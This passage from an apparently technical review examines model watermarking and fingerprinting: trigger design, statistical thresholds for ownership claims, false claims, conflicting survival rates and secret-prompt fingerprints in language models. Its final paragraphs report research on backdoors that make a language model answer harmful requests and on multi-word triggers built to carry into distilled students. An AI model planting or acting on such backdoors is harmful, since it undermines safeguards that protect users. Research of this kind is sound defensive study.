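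Hu and colleagues' results include another exception, the class-feature watermark of Xiao and colleagues, which gives one label to pictures from several outside classes. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, and the test identified every fine-tuned copy and every student. On Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs, it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. These results show that a label-only mark can survive without a large loss of accuracy. But the T2S models started from a lower accuracy than those of Hu and colleagues, and a mark is easier to hide among a model's mistakes when the model already makes more of them.

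### Reading the mark below the top answer

Hu and colleagues' alternative, TOPMark, leaves the model's top prediction unchanged and puts the mark in the probabilities of the other classes. The triggers are altered training examples, such as rotated photographs, and the owner assigns each a secret bit, 0 or 1, instead of a class. To read the bit, the owner ignores the top prediction and uses a cryptographic hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key to divide the remaining classes into two groups. The group with the higher average probability gives the bit.

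For example, a model might give an image of a rotated horse a 70 per cent probability for "horse". If the four classes in group 0 receive 2, 3, 1 and 2 per cent, their average is 2 per cent. If the five in group 1 receive 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2 per cent, their average is 4.4 per cent. Group 1 has the higher average, so the bit is 1, and the model still answers "horse". An additional loss trains the model to produce the right bit on each trigger.

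TOPMark reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points on six datasets of images, text and tabular records. In the main tests, at least 95 per cent of the attacked models could still be identified, with the threshold again set so that one unmarked model in twenty would be wrongly flagged. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of newsgroup posts, the top three probabilities were enough. Extraction with hard labels on CIFAR-100 lowered the detection rate to 55 per cent, but the student's accuracy also fell to 52.5 per cent.

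The method works only if the suspect service returns probabilities, and a copier can choose to return only the top class. Each trigger is also weaker evidence, because an innocent model gets half of the bits right by chance. With 50 triggers, the owner needs 34 matches for a p-value below 0.01, compared with 11 when the labels are random choices among ten classes.

### Separating inheritance from coincidence

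A trigger that transfers easily from one network to another may also work on a network that was trained independently, because many networks trained on similar data misclassify the same images in the same way. For example, independent models matched more than half of the CIFAR-10 triggers that Pautov and colleagues selected for their stability.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, tried to find images that the owner's model and its students mislabel in the same way but independently trained models do not. They call these images conferrable adversarial examples. The search takes place after training, so it does not reduce the accuracy of the owner's model. The method therefore relies on a fingerprint, a set of identifying behaviours that the model already has, rather than a planted watermark.

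The owner trains 18 students on the model's answers and 18 reference models on true labels. If a share $s$ of the students and a share $r$ of the reference models give image $x$ the wrong label $t$, the image's score is

$$\text{Confer}(x;t)=s\,(1-r)$$

An image that fools every student and half of the reference models scores 0.5. The owner makes small changes to images to raise this score, then keeps those that reach 0.95. With 18 models in each group, an image must fool every student and no reference model, because a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944.

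The separation was weaker on models that had not been used to select the images. With the smallest changes to the images, new students gave the chosen answer on 85 per cent of the images and new reference models on 42 per cent. With the largest changes, the figures were 98 and 75 per cent. The selected images had evidently suited the 36 models used to choose them. Still, at an intermediate size of change, every new student in the test scored higher than every new reference model, so a suitable threshold could separate the groups.

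The reference models matched often for at least two reasons. The chosen labels were often natural mistakes, such as cat for dog or truck for automobile, that an independent model is also likely to make. Reference models trained on the same dataset as the owner's model also tended to share its weaknesses. Those trained on CINIC, a related dataset with the same ten classes, matched significantly less often. An innocent developer who uses the same public data as the owner is therefore more likely to be falsely matched, so the owner should include models trained on that data when setting the threshold.

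### Why a shared label breaks the test

The binomial test relies on a separate random label for each trigger. If all the triggers share one label, they are no longer independent trials, because a single bias in the model can determine the result on every trigger.

*ChainMarks* (2025) gives an extreme example. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier assigned 99.62 per cent of ten million random inputs to one class and none to five of the ten classes. A CIFAR-100 classifier assigned 94.33 per cent to one class and none to 49 others.

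Suppose an owner uses 50 such noise images as triggers and gives them all one randomly chosen label. One time in ten, that label is the class an innocent model assigns to nearly all such images, so the model matches nearly all 50. A test that requires 11 matches would wrongly flag innocent models about 10 per cent of the time, instead of less than 1 per cent. Adding more noise images would not help, because the model would put nearly all of them in the same class too. If each image had a separate random label, the same model would match only about five.

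Yang and colleagues apply the binomial formula to 2,000 collages that share one label, with ten classes and a threshold of 20 per cent, and conclude that a false match is extremely unlikely. But an innocent model that assigns a quarter of such collages to the target class would almost certainly exceed the threshold. *DAWN* (2019), whose method marks a model by altering a few of the answers the model returns, uses the same formula but warns that it holds only if matches with the wrong class remain random.

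*ChainMarks* varies the labels by deriving them from the owner's digital signature, and calculates a threshold for each model. For its CIFAR-10 classifier, it concludes that requiring 14 matches out of 100 keeps the risk of a false match below one in ten million. The calculation assumes that an innocent model matches ten triggers on average. But if a model puts nearly all noise in one class, it gets about as many matches as there are labels of that class. In a random sequence of 100 labels, a given class appears 14 or more times in about 12 per cent of cases.

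### Setting the threshold with unmarked models

A safer approach is to measure how often unmarked models match the trigger labels. Lukas and colleagues did this in their comparison of watermarks, testing 100 trigger sets per scheme on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They set each threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5 per cent of the time. For entangled watermarks, the threshold was 5 per cent of the triggers on CIFAR-10 but 16 per cent on ImageNet, even though random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would match only 0.1 per cent. An owner therefore cannot reuse a threshold from one task on another.

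The threshold can also depend on how other developers train their models. When the triggers are adversarial examples with correct labels, a model trained to resist such examples will match more of those labels, even if its developer never used the owner's model.

If the triggers share a label, the number of unmarked models matters more than the number of triggers. Suppose an owner tests $n$ independently trained models and none passes the threshold. With 95 per cent confidence, the true false-accusation rate is then below

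$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 models this limit is about 14 per cent, and an owner would need 299 models to bring it below 1 per cent. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (2021) instead fits normal curves to the match rates of unmarked and marked graph networks, and uses them to calculate thresholds with error rates below 0.01 per cent. Confirming a rate that low by counting would take about 30,000 unmarked models. The paper also shows that the two groups' average match rates differ significantly, but a difference in averages does not show which group a particular suspect model belongs to.

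The comparison models should also include some that their developers have compressed or retrained. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) used a test designed to have a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The test still flagged one student of an unmarked teacher after fine-pruning, which removes rarely active units and then trains the model further. The experiment covered 100 combinations of such students and attacks, so a single false positive could easily be chance.

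A stricter matching threshold accuses fewer innocent developers but misses more copies. *LiteGuard* (2026), a fingerprinting proposal, warns that a false accusation can lead to unnecessary legal proceedings and damage a company's reputation. It recommends treating a match as a reason to investigate, not as a final verdict.

### Claims made in bad faith

The discussion so far has assumed an honest owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies accusers who deliberately choose triggers that most models for a task will misclassify in the same way. Random labels protect against such false claims only if someone else can check that the accuser drew them at random.

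The study tested six watermarking and fingerprinting schemes with three kinds of match-rate threshold. The most lenient was the highest rate among independent models, the strictest was the lowest rate among models derived from the owner's, and the third was an average over both groups. False claims succeeded against all six schemes at the average threshold and against five at the strictest. For the watermark of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an innocent model with a different design and different training images matched 94.3 per cent of the false triggers, well above the strictest threshold of 48 per cent. False claims also succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which matched about 68 per cent of the triggers.

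*FIT-Print* (2025) likewise found three fingerprinting methods vulnerable to false claims and proposes targeted fingerprints as a remedy.

Committing to the triggers in advance gives more protection if a trusted timestamp shows that the commitment predates the suspect model, because the accuser then cannot have designed the triggers around that model. But Liu and colleagues placed their accusers under this restriction, and the claims still succeeded because the triggers worked on most models for the task. They also knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

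They suggest that a judge train several independent models and reject any claim that would also accuse those models. An accuser could learn to get past this check by submitting many claims, so the judge would have to limit the number or charge for them. The judge could instead choose the triggers, but for a watermark, every owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though few would ever need to bring a claim.

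Developers can protect themselves from false accusations by training their models to resist adversarial examples. In one CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the match rate on false triggers from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, but also the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

*ChainMarks* limits what an accuser can choose. The owner picks a secret seed and repeatedly applies a one-way function to it, using each result as a trigger. Adjusting one trigger to get a desired answer would break its link to the others. An accuser can still try many seeds, and a million tries will on average find one that passes a one-in-a-million test, so the threshold has to account for how many seeds an accuser could try.

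## How far can published survival rates be trusted?

An owner choosing a watermark has to rely largely on other people's tests, which often disagree. Four studies have extracted CIFAR-10 models that carried an entangled watermark, which trains a model to represent triggers and ordinary images in similar ways. The table gives the percentage of triggers that survived in the student models.

| Study | Conditions | Survival |
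|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Owner's images, relabelled by the owner's model | 18.74 |
| Kim and colleagues | Soft labels | 51.01 |
| Kim and colleagues | Hard labels | 36.05 |
| Kim and colleagues | Soft and true labels | 1.64 |
| Ngo and colleagues | Hard labels, stamped-text triggers | 8.50 |
| Ngo and colleagues | Hard labels, three other kinds of trigger | 65.00 to 69.00 |
| *T2S* | Soft labels | 15.00 |
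| *T2S* | Hard labels | 0.60 |
| *T2S* | Soft labels, 20 million generated queries | 87.40 |

One method on one dataset has therefore scored anything from 0.6 to 87.4 per cent.

### Why the entangled watermark scored so differently

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The published figures of 18.74 (Jia and colleagues) and 15.00 (*T2S*) are similar but describe very different outcomes. Jia and colleagues subtracted the false-match rate, and their student kept nearly three quarters of a mark that was weak to begin with. In *T2S*, the owner's model gave the chosen answer on every trigger and unmarked models gave it on none, so the student lost 85 per cent of a strong mark.

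The form of the answers explains some of the variation within each study, but it doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues' soft-label figure is more than three times the one in T2S.

Published survival rates conflict most for hard labels. Ngo and colleagues and the T2S team both used 18-layer residual networks and queried the owner's model with its own training images. Yet survival was at least 65 per cent for three of Ngo and colleagues' four trigger types and 0.6 per cent in T2S. The choice of trigger probably matters, since survival was only 8.50 per cent for Ngo and colleagues' stamped text, perhaps the closest to the white squares of the original method. The accuracy of the marked models may matter too. Entangling lowered accuracy by about six percentage points in Ngo and colleagues' model and by about one in the T2S model. With hard labels, a mark can reach a student only through the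 marked model's wrong answers, and the less accurate model probably gave more of them.

Some of Ngo and colleagues' matches may also be coincidences, since they did not report how often unmarked networks matched their triggers.

Differences in software may also contribute. The T2S team ran the entangled watermark with code from Lukas and colleagues' comparison. Xiao and colleagues described the watermark's transfer to students as strong, although their copier made 25,000 queries, half as many as in T2S. Both studies used an 18-layer residual network, so depth cannot explain their different results. Their extraction attacks differed, and their training settings may have differed too.

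Entangled marks survived better than ordinary ones in the tests by Jia and colleagues, in T2S with both soft and hard labels, and for all four of Ngo and colleagues' trigger types. The size of the advantage was less consistent. An owner can therefore have some confidence that entangling helps, but much less in any particular percentage.

### A baseline that would not settle

Mei and colleagues, the T2S team, also tried to test MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine images from two ordinary classes. They report that they could not establish a reliable baseline and left it out of their comparison. They say the MEA-Defender paper gives CIFAR-10 survival rates of 84.40 per cent in one table and 71.05 per cent in another, under what they describe as identical conditions. When they ran the released code, they obtained lower rates than most of the published ones.

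Yang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues had more success, all finding that the mark could survive well in CIFAR-10 student models. But the method can also make the owner's model much less accurate. Xiao and colleagues found a drop of more than 10 per cent, which they attribute to the complexity of the method's training losses. A replication that fails to reproduce the survival rate may have made a different trade-off between the mark's survival and accuracy on the task, but a reader can tell only if the study reports both.

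### Eleven schemes under common tests

Testing many methods in the same way removes some of these differences. Lukas and colleagues did this for eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that inventors had usually tested only their own scheme, against a small set of attacks. When all eleven faced the same attacks, none withstood every one. No single attack from earlier work removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did, and the models stayed accurate.

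Some watermarking schemes failed against ordinary ways of deriving one model from another that nobody had previously tried on watermarks. Others failed against attacks adapted to the scheme. A high survival rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and a test that omits common copying methods can make a weak watermark look robust.

Lukas and colleagues let the owner choose the best settings for each scheme, then let the attacker choose the best settings in response. They counted a scheme as robust only if some setting withstood every attack. Failing such a demanding test does not mean that a mark usually disappears. The study also predates margin-based marks, MEA-Defender and T2S.

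Lukas and colleagues also state why survival means little by itself. Let $E(M)$ be the list of results that the owner's test reads from model $M$, and let $\Delta$ be the share of positions on which two lists agree. For a marked model $\hat M$, a copy $M'$ and an unrelated model $M_0$, a good watermark needs both

$$\Delta\big(E(\hat M),E(M')\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\big(E(\hat M),E(M_0)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

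for some small $\varepsilon$. The first condition is robustness and the second is integrity. A test that reports a match for every trigger on every model satisfies the first condition perfectly. Only the second reveals that it is useless.

### Measuring the student as well as the original

A graph neural network classifies items using their own features and those of the items linked to them. For example, it might sort computer products into categories partly by which products customers buy together. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve extraction attacks and twelve defences on ten graphs of linked items. They ran every attack against every defended model, then checked for the watermark in the student, where an owner would need to find it.

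The table shows results for four watermarks on the graph of computer products, which has ten classes. The copier's query budget was a quarter the size of the test set. Agreement is the share of test items on which the student and the original give the same answer, and all figures are percentages.

| Watermark | Agreement | Mark in the original | Mark in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 71.1 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
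| RandomWM | 85.3 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| SurviveWM | 74.6 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| ImperceptibleWM | 84.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

All four watermarks would score perfectly in a test of the original models. In the student models, SurviveWM scored the same as random guessing among ten classes, and RandomWM scored little more. Only BackdoorWM, which teaches the network to respond to a planted pattern of features, kept a substantial part of its mark.

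Even that result depends heavily on the attack. The 59.2 per cent is the median across twelve attacks, whose results ranged from 5 to 70 per cent, with a mean of 49.7. BackdoorWM's results varied just as widely on other graphs.

| Graph | Classes | Lowest attack | Median | Highest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer products | 10 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 70.0 |
| Photo products | 8 | 16.7 | 47.9 | 66.7 |
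| Computer-science authors | 15 | 2.2 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Physics authors | 5 | 13.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| Product ratings | 5 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Wikipedia text | 18 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 31.9 |

A researcher who tried one attack on one graph could have concluded that the mark almost always survives or that it almost never does.

A student that copies the original model poorly can still appear to keep the watermark. On the product ratings, one attack produced students that agreed with the original on only 41.2 per cent of items but matched 94.0 per cent of the triggers. A poor student may assign one class to most of its inputs, and if that is the class the owner chose for the triggers, it will match most of them without having learned them.

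Some of the percentages also come from very few observations. On Cora, a small citation graph, BackdoorWM had a survival rate of 33.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 57.7, under two of the twelve attacks. Scores of 0, 0 and 100 in three runs would produce those figures, so the watermark appears to have survived in one student out of three, rather than a third of it surviving in every student.

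Zhao and colleagues' benchmark fixed each watermark's settings across all the graphs, whereas Lukas and colleagues let the owner choose them. Fixed settings make methods easier to compare, but they don't show the best that each one can do. ImperceptibleWM reduced accuracy on Cora by about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 0.34 in its inventors' tests, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the fixed settings. Some watermarks were also weak before anyone copied the model. Across the ten graphs, the median match rate in the protected model was 72.00 per cent for RandomWM and 21.76 per cent for SurviveWM.

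### How a broken original produces a perfect score

The BackdoorWM paper had reported that its watermark survived distillation. Zhao and colleagues repeated that test to check whether their benchmark had treated BackdoorWM unfairly. They trained a new student of the same design on the original model's softened output probabilities, with five runs on each of five graphs. The table gives median percentages.

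| Graph | Original's accuracy | Mark in the original | Mark in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer products | 55.8 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Photo products | 87.2 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| PubMed citations | 77.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CiteSeer citations | 69.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia text | 43.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The claim held on some graphs and failed completely on others. The 90 per cent for computer products should be compared with the 70 per cent beside it, not with the 59.2 per cent from the main benchmark. An appendix also gives that benchmark figure as 55 per cent.

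In two of the five runs on computer products, the original model collapsed during training and gave every input the same label. Its accuracy was below 10 per cent. Suppose the owner's chosen label for the triggers is "keyboard" and the collapsed model labels every product "keyboard". It matches every trigger, so the watermark appears to be in place. A student model trained on its outputs learns to do the same, so the survival rate is 100 per cent, although neither model distinguishes triggers from other products.

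Comparison with unmarked models would not expose this error, because a normal model would rarely label the triggers as keyboards and the broken student would look like a clear copy. Two other checks do expose it: comparing the student's accuracy with the original's, and counting how often the student gives the chosen label on inputs without a trigger. If that rate is as high as on the triggers, the student gives the label whether or not a trigger is present and has not learned the watermark.

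By Zhao and colleagues' measure, all five runs were effective, including the two that collapsed. Without those two, the students matched 80, 70 and 30 per cent of the triggers. The median is still 70, but it now comes from three runs that differ by as much as 50 percentage points. The baseline is also weak, because they compared the students with an untrained network with random weights. The relevant comparison is with an independently trained model, which could favour the chosen label for reasons unrelated to the watermark.

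A related problem seems to have affected Integrity, a check that compares a suspect model's answers on selected queries with the original's. For students of the computer-products model, the paper's summary table reports a perfect Integrity score and perfect agreement between student and original. The corrected score is 48.0 per cent, and the corrected agreement is 49.1 per cent. Any student can agree perfectly with an original that gives the same answer to every query. The corrected analysis checked for such originals and found none in ten runs.

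### A pass mark that luck can reach

A yes-or-no criterion can also make a lost mark look like a partial success. SurviveWM's inventors count a trial as effective if the tested model matches more triggers than two reference models, one clean and one random. Zhao and colleagues applied this rule to MSRC-9, a set of small graphs that the inventors had used. The protected models matched 88.2 per cent of the triggers. The median student matched only 5.9 per cent, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight classes, yet 42 per cent of the trials counted as effective.

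If three models all match by luck and never tie, each has the highest score a third of the time. A student with no trace of the mark would then pass in about 33 per cent of trials, so a pass rate of 42 per cent is only about 9 points above chance.

The attacks also differed in a way the average doesn't show. Three attacks with artificially generated queries passed in every trial, and their students matched 41 to 47 per cent of the triggers. The other nine passed in 22 per cent of trials on average. This fits the T2S result for image classifiers, in which generated queries preserved even simple marks. According to Zhao and colleagues, the inventors' published rate of over 90 per cent was for the protected model, not the student.

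### Whether a surviving mark lasts

Most extraction tests end once the student is trained, but a real copier would hold the student's weights and could keep changing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore asked whether a mark that survives extraction also survives later modification.

One paper argues that earlier tests of whether entangled watermarks survive removal were too easy. It proves that, in multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, greater entanglement raises the minimum of a quantity that earlier work had linked to resistance against removal. Entangled marks should therefore resist general-purpose removal methods, and none of the eight existing methods tested removed every mark. A removal method designed for entangled marks cut the match rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79 per cent, while the models' accuracy stayed within 1.15 per cent of its earlier level.

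One weakness of trigger-set watermarks comes from how owners make most triggers. If an owner labels a photograph of a car as "car" and the same photograph with a stamp added as "airplane", the model must place a decision boundary between the two versions. A later change to the model that disturbs this boundary can destroy the watermark without harming the rest of the task.

In the class-feature watermark of Xiao and colleagues, no trigger closely resembles an ordinary input with a different label. The owner collects varied pictures from outside the model's task and gives them all one label, so that the model learns an additional class. During training, the owner also makes this class share features with the task, which helps it carry over to a student model, and keeps its members close together, so that extraction does not scatter them. After both extraction and later modification, at least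 70.15 per cent of the triggers still worked across the types of data they tested.

This is stronger evidence than survival after extraction alone, but the same team designed both the watermark and the modification, which exploits a weakness that the new mark was built to avoid. A copier who knew about the additional class might attack it differently, and Lukas and colleagues' results suggest that such adapted attacks are the main threat. The T2S mark has been tested only against general-purpose treatment at this stage. More than 95 per cent of its triggers still worked in students whose weights had been compressed to four bits, but that compression was not designed to remove a watermark.

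### What a survival rate needs beside it

The T2S entry for the entangled watermark shows why a survival rate needs context. The 15.00 per cent is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.12. The owner's model was 89.15 per cent accurate and matched every trigger, an unmarked model was 90.05 per cent accurate and matched none, and the student was 87.10 per cent accurate. The copier sent 50,000 of the owner's training images and received soft labels, and both networks had the same design. These details let a reader rule out that the rate was low because the owner's model was inaccurate, the watermark was poorly embedded or the student failed to learn the task.

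A full report of a survival rate would also state how many triggers were used, whether they share a label, and whether the student model started from random weights or the owner's. It would show results for each attack separately, because a median can hide an attack that removes the watermark every time. It would include runs in which training failed and explain how the researchers counted them.

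Owners need to know what share of stolen models they would catch and what share of innocent ones they would accuse. Zhao and colleagues report both rates for GrOVe, a method that identifies graph networks by their internal representations instead of triggers. It recognised 74 per cent of the students and wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of the unrelated models. An average survival rate does not show either rate. An average of 50 per cent could mean that half the students keep every trigger and half keep none, in which case the owner catches half of them. It could also mean that every student keeps half of its triggers, in which case the owner could catch them all if the false-match rate is low.

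## Secret prompts in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, far more options than an image classifier has. Its owner can still plant a trigger set by training the model to give fixed replies to a few secret prompts. Researchers usually call these prompt-reply pairs "fingerprints", although the owner plants them in the same way as a classifier's watermark.

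A language model's large vocabulary makes chance matches rare. Suppose an owner has ten secret prompts and draws a one-token reply to each at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. An innocent model has at most a 1 in 32,000 chance of matching any one reply, and about a 4 in 100 million chance of matching at least two of the ten. A ten-class image classifier would match at least two of ten random labels 26 per cent of the time, and its owner would need five matches for a p-value below 0.01. As with image labels, the owner must draw a separate random reply for each prompt for this calculation to hold.

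### Instructional fingerprinting

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave each model ten secret prompts. Each was a string of characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The reply was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. They trained each model on these pairs and about fifty ordinary instructions. The ordinary instructions kept the model from producing nonsense. Training a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute.

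The marked models were then fine-tuned on instruction datasets of 15,000 to 52,000 examples, with three passes through each. When the owner had planted the mark by updating all the weights, only 32 to 44 per cent of the prompts still worked in most of the models. A much shorter trigger, the letters "cf", did not survive at all in those models.

Xu and colleagues made the watermark much more durable with two changes. They rewrote each prompt as a dialogue in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt a string, and they trained the model to predict only the reply, rather than both the string and the reply. They then fine-tuned four models separately on three datasets, retraining all the weights. Every prompt still worked in 11 of the 12 resulting copies, and 75 per cent worked in the other. Every prompt also still worked after low-rank training, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns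 a small correction to them.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a secret string starts with fragments that also occur in ordinary text, so if the model learns to predict the string, later training on those fragments can interfere with the mark. But the reply depends on the whole string, which ordinary data almost never contain. The dialogue form was also easier to learn. Its training loss started at about 1, a typical token probability of 37 per cent, while the original form's loss started above 3, a probability below 5 per cent.

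However, the durable version was less selective. After fine-tuning, one model with 13 billion weights gave the hedgehog reply to 36 per cent of similar strings that were not secret prompts. Someone who copies the model can also filter out garbled inputs before they reach it.

### Thousands of prompts with plausible replies

An owner who reveals a secret prompt in a dispute may not be able to use it again, because other copiers can then block it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore looked for a way to plant thousands of secret prompts. Ordinary English prompts are hard to filter, but pairing more than 256 of them with random replies noticeably harmed Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers suspected that the random replies caused the harm, because a model has to change a great deal to continue a natural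 sentence with a random word.

Nasery and colleagues choose replies that are unusual but sensible. The unmarked model ranks every possible next token by probability. The owner skips the top tokens that together reach 80 per cent and picks one of the next three at random. For "The soup was far too", the model might give "hot" 50 per cent, "salty" 25 and "spicy" 10. The owner skips these and chooses among the next three, perhaps "sweet", "thick" and "cold". Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs of secret prompts and replies in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores.

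Plausible replies weaken the guarantee against chance matches. An innocent model could favour the same three candidates, so it might match one prompt in three. For $M$ prompts, $m$ matches and $k$ candidates, the probability of a false accusation is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac{M}{k}\Big)^2\right)$$

With 1,024 prompts and three candidates, the owner needs 401 matches to bring this limit below one in a thousand. The limit is conservative, because the unmarked model gave the chosen replies an average probability of only 1.4 per cent.

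Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned marked models with two passes through Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. The table shows the results for 1,024 secret prompts planted in Llama-3.1-8B, with and without two safeguards the owner can use while planting the mark. One moves the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values after every training step, and the other mixes text generated by the unmarked model into the training data.

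| Replies | Safeguards | Benchmark score | Prompts surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9 |
| Plausible | No | 58.0 | 97.1 |
| Plausible | Yes | 61.1 | 77 |

Plausible replies improved both the benchmark score and the share of prompts that survived fine-tuning. The safeguards raised the score further but made the mark easier to erase, probably because they narrowed the gap in probability between each secret reply and the alternatives. The prompts that fine-tuning erased tended to be those whose replies had been less probable in the marked model. When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 prompts with the safeguards, just over 60 per cent survived. This was a smaller share than when they planted fewer prompts, but many more prompts survived in total.

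The amount and type of fine-tuning data also affected how many secret prompts survived. Survival fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples, so each doubling removed a similar share of the prompts. A mathematics dataset erased fewer prompts than Alpaca, even when the two were about the same size. Nasery and colleagues suggest that mathematics questions interfere less because they are less like the secret prompts. This may also explain why random strings survived better than English prompts with random replies.

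Rehearsal can also help watermarks in language models survive fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues simulated fine-tuning while planting the mark and trained the model to keep giving its secret replies afterwards. Without the other safeguards, this raised survival from 97.1 to 99.3 per cent.

### Four methods under the same fine-tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, compared these two methods with Chain & Hash and *CTCC* on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. Chain & Hash, introduced in *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024), uses a cryptographic hash to assign each secret question one of 256 replies. An unrelated model would match at least two of ten such replies by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time. In *CTCC* (2025), the trigger is a relation between messages in a conversation, such as a contrast between an earlier message and a later one.

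Sun and colleagues used low-rank training both to plant every mark and to fine-tune the marked models. The datasets were two general instruction sets (Alpaca and Dolly), 38,400 mathematics examples and a collection of French conversations. They adjusted the number of passes so that each dataset supplied about the same amount of text. The table gives the number of matches, and its last column is for new student models trained on the marked model's ordinary replies.

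| Method | Prompts tested | Marked model | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After maths | After French | New students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scalable | 1,024 | 689 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain & Hash | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| CTCC | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The first two methods did much worse here than in their inventors' experiments. Low-rank planting is a likely reason for the instructional prompts' poor results, since Xu and colleagues had found that it made marks easier to erase. The scalable mark was weak even before fine-tuning, when the model matched only 67 per cent of its prompts, compared with about 99 per cent for Nasery and colleagues' larger model. Sun and colleagues also had to reconstruct the replies for Chain & Hash because the public release did not include the full set. Their results may therefore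 understate what these methods can do.

CTCC may have survived perfectly because the model learned a rule instead of memorising a few strings. Its training data included 461 conversations that should trigger the reply and 428 that should not. But its training also ran for 1,416 steps, compared with 400 for the instructional mark, so the comparison does not show whether the rule or the longer training made the difference. However, when Sun and colleagues removed half of the 3-billion-weight model's connections, the model did not give the expected reply to any of the CTCC prompts.

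Another way to avoid forgetting is to use prompts that already work on an unmarked model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts with multiple-choice questions and searches for added text that pushes the owner's model towards an answer it would otherwise rarely give. It keeps a prompt only if the added text makes an unlikely answer likely. With a required margin of 2 on the paper's log-odds scale, for example, the answer's probability must rise from at most 12 per cent to at least 88 per cent.

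Chance matches become common again because there are only four possible answers. Wu and colleagues also found that pushing the owner's model harder can make a prompt work on independent models. Even so, a randomly chosen altered copy would outscore a randomly chosen independent model about 98.6 per cent of the time, averaged over four model families. These prompts exploit tendencies the model already has, so they cannot show whether an arbitrary planted reply would survive.

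A mark can still be present when a test on a suspect service fails, because the service may add its own instructions to every request. In Nasery and colleagues' tests, such instructions reduced the match rate from 99.2 to 55.1 per cent without any further training. Planting the mark with a variety of instructions brought the rate back up to 98.5 per cent. Paraphrasing the prompts can be more damaging. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it eliminated every match for the instructional mark in all three models.

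### Students trained on ordinary replies

Many fine-tuning datasets consist of another model's replies. GPT-4, for example, generated the replies in one of the datasets that Xu and colleagues used. A LLaMA model trained on them is in a sense GPT-4's student, but it started from LLaMA weights that already carried the secret prompts. The test therefore shows whether LLaMA's mark survives fine-tuning, but not whether a mark planted in GPT-4 would reach the student.

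In a more relevant test, Sun and colleagues collected 1,000 replies from the marked model for each marking method and trained a new student on them, using seven different mixtures of general instructions and school mathematics questions. The copier saw only text, and the queries included none of the secret prompts. No student matched any secret prompt. The contrast with ordinary fine-tuning was sharpest for CTCC, which kept all 95 matches after fine-tuning but had none in any student.

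Weak training could explain this, because each student received fewer than 50 weight updates. But the same procedure transferred a different kind of mark, which Sun and colleagues had planted in the model's ordinary replies to mathematics questions. When 50 of the 1,000 queries were mathematics questions, 57 of 100 test replies carried that mark. The ownership test failed when the queries included no mathematics questions. The students evidently learned a mark when the queries elicited replies that carried it, as the coverage argument predicts.

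The scalable prompts were ordinary instructions from Dolly, yet no student learned any of their replies. Resembling a normal request is evidently not enough for a prompt's secret reply to be passed on. The student may instead have learned the usual answer from the replies to similar requests, as with a mislabelled photograph.

In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, the student received much more information. It learned from the teacher's full token probabilities and started as an unmarked Llama 2 model, from the same family as its teacher. Even so, none of the six existing backdoors transferred reliably. The triggers were meant to make the model answer harmful requests, which the students sometimes did without a trigger. Adding the trigger did not change or lowered how often they answered for three backdoors, and raised it by at most 3 percentage points for the others.

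The multi-word triggers that De Muri and colleagues designed to transfer did much better, and worked on up to about 60 per cent of requests to the student models. Each word on its own slightly raised the probability of the target behaviour in the teacher, and the student learned from that shift. Most of the teacher's written replies showed no sign of the backdoor, so someone who copied the model using only its text would receive much less of this signal.

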